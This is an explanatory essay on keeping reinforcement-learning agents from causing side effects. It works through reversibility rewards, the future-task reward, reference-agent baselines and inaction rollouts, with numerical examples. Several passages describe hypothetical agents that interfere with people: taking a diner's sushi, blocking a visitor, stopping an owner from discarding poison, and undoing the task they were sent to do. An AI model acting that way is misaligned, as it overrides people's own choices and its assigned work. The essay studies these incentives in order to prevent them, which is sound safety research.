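# Avoiding Side Effects by Preserving the Value of Possible Future Tasks

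## Side effects and the terms used to describe them

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that its task does not require and that people would not want. The stock example is a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the shortest path, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in its reward discourages this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this example to argue that an agent whose objective covers only one part of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and may do great damage for a tiny gain on its task.

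Breaking eggs is not a side effect of making an omelette, because the task requires it. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent also has no need to avoid an unplanned change that everybody likes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) restricts the term to effects that would remain even if an oracle gave the agent the best possible behaviour for its reward. More training cannot remove these effects, because the fault is in the reward. The definition therefore excludes things a robot breaks while it is still learning to walk.

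Researchers have looked for an addition to the reward that would make an agent careful with things its designers didn't list in the reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) proposed giving the agent an extra reward for leaving future tasks possible.

### Why a list of prohibitions fails

Penalising the robot for breaking the vase would protect only the vase. The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every such disruption. The designer meant something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense", but did not write down what common sense requires.

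In practice, designers watch the agent, find something it should not have done, add a negative reward for it, and train the agent again. This is tedious, and it cannot cover effects that the designer neither foresaw nor observed. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete files unnecessarily while eliminating a computer virus.

According to Lindner and colleagues, the reward a designer should write has a task part, which defines success at the job, and an environment part, which covers how the agent should treat everything else. The task part is easier to write because the designer built the agent for that job, though it can still go wrong. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a racing agent that collected checkpoint rewards instead of completing the race. The environment part has to cover anything that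 might happen outside the task, so designers are more likely to leave something out of it. Turner hopes designers will be able to specify only what the agent should do and leave the rest to a general method.

One method might prevent side effects across many tasks, since some effects, such as knocking over furniture, are bad whether the robot is painting, cleaning or carrying boxes. People have also arranged most environments to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than to help. This second argument holds only on average, and it doesn't apply when the environment is already in a bad state, such as a house on fire.

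The difficulty resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 for programs that reason in formal logic. A rule that painting an object changes its colour does not imply that the object stays where it was, so someone has to add a separate rule for that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*, M actions and N properties require almost MN such rules. Logicians have more or less solved their version by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This assumption does not help the robot's designer, because even if the robot predicts that the vase will break, its reward contains no penalty for breaking it.

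### States, actions, rewards and values

The proposed remedies use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position, the box's position, and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as taking a step or staying put. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. For example, "walk straight ahead until you reach the wall" is a policy. The *reward function* $r$ assigns a number to each state. For the robot, it is 1 when the box reaches the far side, which ends the task, and 0 in every other state.

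Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the *return* is the total after this shrinking:

$$G = r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2) + \dots$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the straight path takes four steps and the detour around the vase takes six, then the straight path has a return of $0.9^4$, about 0.66, and the detour has a return of $0.9^6$, about 0.53. The *optimal value function* $V^*(s)$ gives the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. At the robot's starting point this is about 0.66, which the robot can achieve only by going through the vase.

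A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines the set of states, the set of actions, the reward function, the discount factor, a starting state $s_0$ and a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on the description of the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the designer's description of the room leaves out the condition of the vase, no side-effect penalty that compares states can detect damage to it.

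Sutton and Barto's examples include a robot that collects empty soda cans and earns +1 for each can. They also suggest two penalties that a designer could add, one for collisions and one for getting shouted at.

### The general form of an impact penalty

An *impact penalty* replaces the list with a single charge for changing the environment. Lindner and colleagues write most of the proposals in one form, which in slightly shortened notation is

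$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that the designer specified. The other symbols stand for three choices that the designer still has to make.

The *baseline* $b_t$ is the state that the actual state is compared with. It could be the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Either choice can give the agent bad incentives in an environment that changes by itself.

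The *deviation measure* $d$ quantifies the difference between the two states. Simple distance measures are unreliable because their results depend on how the states are described. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as constant or as constantly changing.

The *penalty weight* $\lambda$ sets how much deviation the agent should accept for a given amount of task reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain its role by comparing the vase and omelette examples. In both, the agent would by default break something irreversibly. The robot can avoid breaking the vase by taking a few extra steps, but the cook cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A moderate penalty outweighs the steps saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette. By contrast, an agent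 under a hard constraint never to make the starting state unreachable would refuse to make the omelette, however large the reward.

### Rewarding the ability to go back

The simplest remedy of this kind pays the agent for keeping the way back open. Krakovna and colleagues trace this *reversibility reward* to work on safe exploration by Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012 and by Eysenbach and colleagues in 2017. The baseline is the starting state $s_0$, and the 2018 paper defines the ability to reach it from the current state $s$ as

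$$\text{Reach}(s, s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(s,\, s_0)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(s, s_0)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ back to $s_0$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for this purpose alone. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the formula reduces to the probability of ever getting back under the best policy, which in a world without chance is either 1 or 0. One can reward the agent for this quantity or charge it for the shortfall, $1 - \text{Reach}$.

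This works in the vase example. Suppose that the penalty applies once, in the state where the robot's task ends, and that $\gamma_r = 1$. A robot that has gone around the vase could still carry the box back to where it found it, so it incurs no penalty and its return stays at 0.53. If the robot goes through the vase, it can never restore the starting state, and its return drops to $0.66 \times (1 - \lambda)$. The detour is therefore better for any weight $\lambda$ above 0.19.

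Suppose the task is to make an omelette, also for a reward of 1. Cooking carefully takes six steps, while cooking unattended on full gas takes four but burns the kitchen. Both methods break an egg, which makes the starting state unreachable, so both incur the same penalty, $\lambda$. The careless omelette returns $0.66 \times (1 - \lambda)$ and the careful one $0.53 \times (1 - \lambda)$, so no weight makes the agent prefer careful cooking. With any weight below 1, the agent burns the kitchen to save two steps. With any weight above 1, both returns are negative, and the agent does best not to cook.

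So once the agent must break an egg, burning the kitchen adds no further penalty. The 2018 paper illustrates the same problem with vases, where the penalty is the same for breaking one as for breaking a hundred. Discounting does not help, because setting $\gamma_r$ below 1 only distinguishes a long way back from a short one, and any state with no way back scores 0. A designer could exempt eggs from the comparison, but would then have to decide what else the recipe may use up, and so would again need a list, this time of what is permitted.

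*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, presents a suite of small test environments, including one where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it back. The agent's reward depends only on reaching the goal, but a separate performance score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. Even the push to the right is strictly irreversible, because an agent that moves the box back ends up on the other side of it.

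In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in the box environment with a penalty for making states unreachable. They tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best, but the agents still put the box in the corner, whether the baseline was the starting state or either of the two alternatives. In the 2020 experiments, the reversibility reward kept the agent away from a vase that it could walk around. In the box environment it made no difference, and the agent caused one side effect per episode with or without it. It also made no difference in two puzzles where the agent had to collect coins that vanish on collection. Collecting the first coin made the starting state unreachable. After that, the agent pushed boxes into irrecoverable positions whenever that was quicker, causing two side effects per episode in the puzzle with two boxes and three in the puzzle with three.

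The experimenters chose these toy worlds to expose particular faults. But this fault follows from the definition, so a larger environment would still have it. The fault would probably be worse there, because many real tasks use something up.

The reversibility reward protects the starting state, but few people want that state for its own sake. Someone who walks into the kitchen tomorrow needs to be able to cook, even if yesterday's eggs are gone. Krakovna and colleagues based their 2020 proposal on the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, which does not reset itself between tasks. For example, a robot that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it. A *future task* is another reward function for the same environment, and putting everything back as it was is one such task. The reversibility reward counts only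 that task, so it treats a missing egg and a fire alike. Counting many possible tasks makes the fire worse, because the missing egg rules out a few of the things anyone might later want to do in the kitchen, while the fire rules out nearly all of them.

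## Scoring a state by the future tasks it leaves possible

Krakovna and colleagues turn this counting of tasks into a second reward, which the agent receives on top of the reward for its current task. In state $s$ the future-task reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

Here $i$ runs over the possible future tasks, $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ when task $i$ supplies the reward. The sum is the state's score, a probability-weighted average of these values. The penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much this score counts relative to the current task. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

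Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, describes a setup in which people will later choose a new task at random, so the agent has to stay able to do the tasks they might choose. In practice, there would be more than one further task, but the 2020 paper simplifies the future to a single one.

### The value of one future task

All the future tasks in the paper have the same form. Task $i$ has a goal state $g_i$, pays 1 when the agent reaches it and 0 anywhere else, and ends there. If the agent needs $N_i(s)$ steps to get from $s$ to the goal by the best policy, discounting shrinks the reward once per step:

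$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal the agent already occupies is worth 1, a goal two steps away is worth 0.81, and a goal it can never reach is worth 0. The expectation matters only when chance affects the number of steps. If the best route takes two steps half the time and four steps otherwise, the value is the average of 0.81 and 0.656, about 0.73.

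Because of the discounting, the score can fall even when the damage is repairable. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2021), suggested to Krakovna that a robot could mend the vase. She replied that mending takes time, so states with an intact vase are still harder to reach than if the robot had walked around it. If the repair takes five steps, a goal that would have been worth 1 is worth $0.9^5$, or 0.59.

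The paper treats every state as an equally likely goal, so $F(i) = 1/|\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The designer then doesn't have to list future tasks, but this choice relies on assumptions about what people want.

### Why the reward is smaller before the task ends

The factor $D(s)$ comes from a second interpretation of the discount factor, which Krakovna and colleagues take from Sutton and Barto's textbook. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 can mean that after each step the current task has a 90% chance of continuing and a 10% chance of ending, in which case the future task begins in that state. The agent therefore receives a tenth of the score in a non-terminal state. In a terminal state the current task is certainly over, so the agent receives the whole score.

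Suppose that the robot finishes after two steps. In the future-task part of its return, the first state's score has a weight of 0.1, the second's has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the last's has a weight of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. These weights add up to 1, as they do for a path of any length, so the future-task part is $\beta$ times a weighted average of the scores along the way. The robot therefore can't increase it just by taking longer. If the robot stood still forever in a state with a score of 0.8, it would get a discounted total of $0.8\beta$ with $D$, but $8\beta$ without it, because it would then collect $0.8\beta$ at every step.

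### A vase and four future goals

In one example, a robot moves on a floor of six tiles in two rows of three. It starts on the top left tile and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the finish, the top right tile. A vase stands on the tile between them. Walking straight across takes two steps and breaks the vase. Going around it through the bottom row takes four steps.

In this example, there are four equally likely future goals: the robot at the start or the finish, with the vase intact or broken. The table gives the number of steps from the finish to each goal and the goal's value for $\gamma = 0.9$.

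| Future goal | Steps if the vase is intact | Value | Steps if the vase is broken | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the finish, vase intact | 0 | 1 | never | 0 |
| At the start, vase intact | 4 | 0.656 | never | 0 |
| At the start, vase broken | 2 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.81 |
| At the finish, vase broken | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.819 | | 0.4525 |

If the robot finishes with the vase intact, it can still reach all four goals. It reaches the last one by stepping onto the vase and back. Once the vase is broken, the robot can never reach two of the goals. The state with the intact vase therefore scores higher, partly because the robot could still break the vase. This is an odd reason to leave it intact, but it follows from treating all four goals alike.

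To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the robot receives the future-task reward only at the end, where $D = 1$. The two routes then have the returns

$$\text{straight across: } 0.81 \times (1 + 0.4525\,\beta) \qquad \text{way round: } 0.656 \times (1 + 0.819\,\beta)$$

With $\beta = 0$ the robot goes through the vase, since 0.81 is more than 0.656. It goes around the vase once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.90.

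The full formula also gives a tenth of the score in each state before the finish, which lowers the threshold to about 0.48. The shortened version discounts the future-task reward more heavily on the longer route, because the whole reward arrives two steps later. The full formula removes this disadvantage because its weights add up to 1 on either route.

The paper's uniform distribution would include more than these four goals. This world has eleven states, because the robot can be on any of six tiles with the vase intact or broken, except that it can't be on the vase's tile while the vase is intact. If all eleven are equally likely goals, the scores become 0.81 and 0.47, and the threshold for the shortened version rises from 0.90 to about 1.02.

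### Estimating the score by simulation

One can work out every value by hand in a world of eleven states. For larger worlds, Krakovna and colleagues give a sampling procedure. At each step of the current task, the agent draws a future task from $F$ and simulates doing it from its present state, following the best policy for that task. If the simulated run reaches the goal within a time limit, it returns the discounted reward. Otherwise it returns 0. The agent does this for several sampled tasks, averages the results and multiplies the average by $\beta$ and $D$. It adds this number to its reward for the current task, takes its next real action, and repeats the procedure from the new state.

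The printed listing discounts by the number of steps since the current task began, while the formula counts steps from the present state. A robot at step 4 that needs two more steps to reach a goal would get $0.9^6$ by the listing and $0.9^2$ by the formula. The formula is surely the intended version, since otherwise the same state would score less because the robot arrived there later.

The procedure relies on the best policy for every future task, which a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues found highly restrictive. The reviewer argued that anyone who already had optimal policies for all goals would probably also have one that avoids side effects. I don't think that follows, because a robot may know how to reach any arrangement of the room without knowing which arrangement its owner wants.

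 Knowing how to get somewhere and knowing where to go are separate problems, and the future-task reward addresses only the second.

The amount of computation this requires is a more serious difficulty. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the reward from a sample of ten future tasks. They also trained a neural network to approximate the values. Half of the network processes the present state, the other half processes the goal, and the network combines the results to estimate the goal's value. They drew the training goals from 100 stored states that the agent had encountered, so a state it had never encountered could not serve as a goal.

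The agent has to learn these values before the reward can discourage side effects. Schimpf and Fluri point out in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that it must learn them either in a training environment, which may differ from the real one, or in the real one, where it may cause damage while learning. They also object that the method assumes the agent can observe the complete state, which is rarely true outside games.

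### Reversibility as a single future task

Suppose $F$ gives probability 1 to a single future task, whose goal is the starting state $s_0$. The sum then has one term, $\text{Reach}(s, s_0)$ with $\gamma_r = \gamma$, which is the discounted ability to get back to the start. Apart from $\beta$ and $D$, this is the reversibility reward. In the vase room, it is 0.656 for finishing with the vase intact and 0 for finishing with it broken.

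Krakovna and colleagues cite *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) for this reward. *Leave no Trace* uses the same quantity to block risky actions, whereas the future-task reward only makes them less attractive. Its method was meant to spare people from resetting a robot's surroundings after every practice attempt. It trains one policy to do the task and another to undo it. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, its value for an action is the probability that the robot can still get back afterwards. When this value falls below a threshold, the reset policy blocks the action and takes over. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78%.

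Eysenbach and colleagues also describe earlier work by Moldovan and Abbeel, which counts an action as safe if the agent can still reach every other state afterward. Like the future-task reward, this test covers all states, but an action can only pass or fail, and breaking an egg fails because the agent can't make it whole again.

Averaging over many tasks restores the difference in score between a missing egg and a fire. In the earlier example, the careful omelette had a return of 0.53 and the careless one 0.66. If a missing egg rules out one in ten of the tasks people might want done in the kitchen, and a fire rules out nine in ten, then, ignoring how long each task takes, the careful omelette returns $0.53 \times (1 + 0.9\,\beta)$ and the careless one $0.66 \times (1 + 0.1\,\beta)$. The agent prefers to cook carefully when the weight $\beta$ is above about 0.30, a preference that no weight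 on the reversibility reward could produce.

Even with a uniform $F$, the reward proposed by Krakovna and colleagues can fail to penalise a side effect that the reversibility reward penalises. An action that moves the agent away from the starting state lowers the term for that state, but it may bring other goals closer and raise their terms by as much. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that their reward penalises all such side effects because a uniform $F$ includes the starting state among its goals.

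Another reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper thought reversibility would work better in a museum, because the future task approach would need a separate task for each statue the robot should avoid. With a uniform $F$, the designer does not have to write those tasks, because every combination of intact and broken statues is already a possible goal. If we ignore distances, half of the combinations have the first statue intact, so breaking it halves the score. Breaking a second halves it again, and breaking the tenth lowers it by less than a thousandth of its original value, which gives the robot little reason to be careful with that statue. This is still an improvement on the reversibility reward, which adds no penalty after the first statue.

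### Tasks that need two scarce things at once

People seldom want one exact state of the world. Someone who asks for flowers in the vase doesn't mind where the robot stands afterwards, and may want several other things too. Krakovna and colleagues still expect single goal states to cover a wide variety of future tasks, because more complex tasks can often be broken down into simple ones. In their example of a room with two vases, an agent that avoids breaking either vase can also do a task that involves both.

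This argument suits vases because using one does not use up the other. It suits eggs less well, because cooking with an egg uses it up. Suppose that a kitchen has two eggs, that an omelette and a cake take one egg each, and that $F$ gives each dish a probability of one half. Ignoring discounting, the kitchen scores 1. If the robot drops an egg, it can still make either dish, so the score remains 1, even though the robot can no longer complete the composite task of making both for the same dinner.

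Adding the dinner as a third goal, and giving each goal a probability of one third, fixes the problem in the example. Dropping the egg then lowers the score from 1 to 0.67. A uniform distribution over complete states already includes the dinner, since a table with both dishes on it is a complete state. The decomposition assumption therefore does little harm when $F$ covers every complete state. It becomes risky when a designer replaces that enormous set with a short list of simple goals, which would be necessary in any realistic kitchen.

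Tasks that extend over time fit the scheme less well. Keeping a greenhouse warm all winter requires fuel every night, and no single state counts as having done it. If a robot wastes half the fuel, the score drops because the robot can no longer reach states with a fuller tank. The size of the drop depends on the share of all states that have a fuller tank, not on whether the remaining fuel will last until spring.

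The general formula works without goal states because $V_i^*$ exists for any reward function, including one that gives reward for each warm night. Krakovna noted on AXRP that reaching a particular state is a special case of satisfying a reward function. Goal states make the values easy to write down as powers of $\gamma$. A designer who knows that people care about the greenhouse could put that task into $F$ directly, but the values would be harder to calculate.

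### What the score leaves out

The score measures what the agent could do from a state, not how good the state is for the people living in it. Krakovna accepted on AXRP that breaking the vase would therefore not matter in a throwaway environment, where nobody would ever want anything else done. Someone fond of the vase might still object to losing it.

Suppose the robot bumps a radio on its way across the room and leaves it playing at full volume. Turning it off again would take one step. Under a uniform $F$, half the goals have the radio off and are now one step further away, while the other half have it on and are one step closer. The average doesn't change, so the robot receives no penalty, however long the radio plays. The reversibility reward does slightly better here because the radio was off at the start.

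The score can also fail to count damage to the agent itself. A reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper remarked that a damaged agent might still be able to perform future tasks.

The score can also make the opposite error by penalizing a welcome loss of options. If a robot safely destroys a bottle of poison, every state containing that bottle becomes unreachable, and the score falls just as it would if the robot broke a vase. Schimpf and Fluri criticize the method more generally for not distinguishing good high-impact actions from bad ones. If the designer asked for the poison to be removed, the task reward can outweigh the drop in score. Otherwise, the robot has a reason to keep the bottle, and even to stop its owner from throwing it away, since the score falls by the same amount whoever disposes of it.

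## Separating the agent's effects from what would have happened anyway

A robot that stops its owner from throwing away a bottle of poison will also stop people from using up things they are entitled to use up. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in 2018 to show this. In a restaurant, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each step the agent takes, and a hungry diner at the end of the belt eats it. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square. But once the diner has eaten the sushi, no future task that involves it can be done, so an agent rewarded for keeping options open does better by taking the dish off the belt. When Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in this gridworld in 2020, the agent took the dish once per episode, even though this lengthened its walk to the goal.

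To treat the diner's meal differently from sushi it throws away itself, the agent needs some account of what would have happened if it had not acted.

### When interference pays

The default behaviour is the baseline policy, written $\pi'$, and in the restaurant it is standing still. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent should depart from the baseline policy only to complete its current task. They count any other departure as interference. To test for an incentive to interfere, they set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the future-task reward is left, and define the value of a policy $\pi$ as

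$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)\right]$$

An *interference incentive* exists if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ has $W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$. Even an agent with no task would then have a reason to do something other than the default.

Their smallest example has two abstract states, which I illustrate with a restaurant. In $x_0$ the dish is on the belt, and in $x_1$ the diner has eaten it. Action $a$ lets the belt run and leads from $x_0$ to $x_1$, while action $b$ holds the dish back and stays in $x_0$. No action leads from $x_1$ back to $x_0$. The baseline policy always takes $a$.

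Each state is the goal of one future task, with probabilities $F(0)$ and $F(1)$. From $x_0$, the agent has already reached one goal and is one step from the other, so the score is $F(0) + \gamma F(1)$. From $x_1$ it can only do task 1, so the score is $F(1)$. All the steps after the starting state have a combined weight of $\gamma$, which gives

$$W_{\pi'} = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\, F(1) \qquad W_{\pi_{\text{int}}} = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\,\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big)$$

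The agent therefore does better by interfering whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this holds if the task with the uneaten dish has a probability above about 0.09. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a probability of 0.01 is enough. A uniform distribution gives that task a probability of 0.5, so the agent holds the dish back. The more weight the agent gives to later rewards, the fewer task distributions lead it to let the diner eat.

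### A reference agent that did nothing

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent, the reference agent. Suppose the real agent has reached state $s_T$ after $T$ steps. The reference agent has followed the baseline policy from $s_0$ for the same number of steps, in its own copy of the world, and has reached $s'_T$. The procedure then draws a future task, and both agents pursue its goal $g_i$ by the best policy for that task. Whichever arrives first waits for the other. The real agent gets the reward of 1 only when both have arrived, so it gains nothing from a goal that the reference agent can't reach.

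If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, both are at the goal after $\max(n, n')$ steps. The paper's first proposition gives the value of the paired task as

$$V_i^*(s_T, s'_T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}\right]$$

The proof of this goes one step at a time. When both agents are at the goal, the exponent is 0 and the value is 1, as required. When neither has arrived, each takes a step, both counts fall by one, and discounting by $\gamma$ makes up for the lower exponent. When only one has arrived, its count stays at 0 and the other's falls by one.

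In a deterministic world, where chance plays no part, the formula reduces to

$$V_i^*(s_T, s'_T) = \min\left(\gamma^{n},\, \gamma^{n'}\right) = \min\big(V_i^*(s_T),\, V_i^*(s'_T)\big)$$

The agent can lose value by becoming less able to complete future tasks than it would be by default, but it can't gain any by becoming more able. In deterministic worlds, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, an earlier penalty for making states harder to reach than they would be by default.

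By the second proposition, an agent in a deterministic world can no longer gain by interfering. For every task and every step, $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$ is at most $\gamma^{n'}$. If we add these terms up with the weights $F(i)$ and the discount factors, the value of any policy is at most the corresponding sum of the $\gamma^{n'}$ terms. The baseline policy $\pi'$ attains this bound because an agent that follows it is always in the same state as the reference agent, so $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$ for every policy $\pi$.

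In the two-state example, the reference agent is in $x_1$ from the first step on, so task 0 gives no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a uniform $F$, adding the reference agent lowers the score for holding the dish back from 0.95 to 0.45 per state, while the score for letting the diner eat stays at 0.5. In the 2020 experiment, the agent with this baseline went straight to its goal without interfering with the sushi.

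The inequality allows ties, so the agent may be indifferent between interfering and not interfering. In the 2018 version of the restaurant, both routes to the goal took the same number of steps, and an agent with no penalty sometimes removed the dish.

The proof also applies the factor $1-\gamma$ to every step, which is correct only for a task that never ends. Suppose the default score is 0.9 until the diner eats at step 5 and 0.5 from then on. An agent that ends its task at step 2 without disturbing anything gets 0.9, because the terminal state receives all the remaining weight. An agent that stands still gets about 0.66. Under the definition above, this is an interference incentive, even though hurrying to the goal does not harm the diner.

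Suppose the baseline policy in the vase room from the previous section is to stand still at the start. The reference agent then needs four steps to stand at the finish with the vase intact, no steps to stay where it is, and two steps to reach either goal with a broken vase. Each entry in the table is the smaller of the two agents' values, for $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Future goal | Reference agent alone | Real agent at the finish, vase intact | Real agent at the finish, vase broken |
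|---|---|---|---|
| At the finish, vase intact | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 |
| At the start, vase intact | 1 | 0.656 | 0 |
| At the start, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| At the finish, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.819 | 0.733 | 0.405 |

Adding the reference agent lowers both scores at the finish, which were 0.819 and 0.4525 without it, because the robot no longer gets credit for being closer to some goals than it would have been at the start. The gap between the scores narrows slightly, and in the shortened version of the calculation the robot now goes around the vase when $\beta$ exceeds about 1.01 instead of 0.90. Even a robot that has broken nothing scores less at the finish than it would by staying at the start, so the task reward has to make up the difference.

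### Events that depend on chance

The proof relies on the two agents being in the same state whenever the real agent follows the baseline policy, but random events can put them in different states. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a room with a vase. A visitor comes in and knocks the vase over 10% of the time. They want the agent to let this happen in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%.

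Suppose that the future task needs an intact vase, and ignore distances. If the agent does nothing, its own vase and the reference agent's vase each survive with probability 0.9. The formula multiplies these probabilities, treating the two outcomes as independent, so both vases survive with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the agent blocks the visitor, its own vase is certain to survive and the probability that both survive rises to 0.9, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

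Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the same chance events for both agents, which in a simulator means giving both runs the same random seed. The visitor then breaks both vases or neither. Doing nothing and blocking the visitor both earn 0.9, so the agent no longer gains anything by blocking the visitor. They don't know how to do this outside a simulator, where nobody can rerun events to find out whether the visitor would have stumbled.

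Lindner and colleagues favour a different comparison, from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's 2017 paper on low-impact AI. It compares the probability of each outcome given the agent's actions with its probability under the default. If the agent does nothing, the vase has a 90% chance of survival, the same as under the default, so the agent incurs no penalty. Blocking the visitor raises that chance to 100%, and breaking the vase lowers it to 0%. This comparison requires good probability estimates but no shared random seed. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had implemented it.

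Randomness also causes a problem for the first proposition. Suppose that a risky route to a goal takes one step or five with equal probability, and a steady route always takes three. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the risky route is worth 0.745 and the steady one 0.729, so the best policy for an agent acting alone takes the risky route. But if the reference agent needs three steps, arriving earlier gains nothing, so the risky route is worth only 0.660 while the steady one is still worth 0.729. Because the formula uses the policy that is best for an agent acting alone, it can understate what the agent could get from the paired task when outcomes are random.

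### Restarting the comparison at every step

The reference agent has done nothing since the task began, which Krakovna and colleagues call the initial mode. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), a related penalty, instead use a stepwise mode, which restarts the comparison at each step. The baseline is then the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

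The stepwise mode penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this mode for that reason, and because an agent that does nothing receives no penalty.

The stepwise mode can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the previous state contains a falling vase that would break even if the agent did nothing, so the mode never penalizes the agent for breaking it.

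An *inaction rollout* is the usual remedy. The agent uses a model of the environment to predict what would follow if it did nothing from now on, and compares this with what would follow if it had also done nothing in the last step. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues averaged the value of each future task over the whole rollout:

$$RV_i(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_i\big(s^{(k)}\big)$$

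Here $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $s$. Suppose a task is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, and a dropped vase breaks two steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rollout value is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$ after the drop and 1 if the agent keeps holding the vase. The agent is now penalized for the difference of 0.81 as soon as it lets go. Turner and colleagues, who proposed AUP, compared the rollouts at a single later step, which takes less computation but misses anything that happens after that step.

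Rollouts can also penalize an agent for damage that it is going to prevent. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The rollout correctly predicts this when the agent opens the door, and the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing means that the door stays open, so the broken vase has become the default and leaving adds no further penalty. The agent therefore has no reason to use a step to close the door.

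In the initial mode, the reference agent never left the house and its vase is intact. An agent that lets the wind break the vase is less able than the reference agent to complete future tasks that need the vase, and it can avoid this by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial mode for the future-task reward because of such cases.

The stepwise version fails partly because its rollout assumes that the agent will open the door and then never act again, which is not what the agent plans to do. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump would have to evaluate it as if it could not prepare for the landing. They propose letting the rollout follow the agent's current policy. An agent that planned to close the door would then receive no penalty for opening it.

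### When the agent should undo its own work

Closing the door is a case of offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. In the initial mode, the agent also has a reason to undo things it was supposed to do. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase falls off the end and breaks unless the agent removes it. The agent receives a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and can then put it back.

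The future-task reward encourages this because the reference agent did nothing and its vase broke. The filter that protects the diner's meal therefore makes every goal with an intact vase worth 0, which removes any reason to protect the vase that the agent was sent to save. A goal with a broken vase counts in full if the agent's vase is already broken, but is worth only 0.729 if breaking it would take three more steps.

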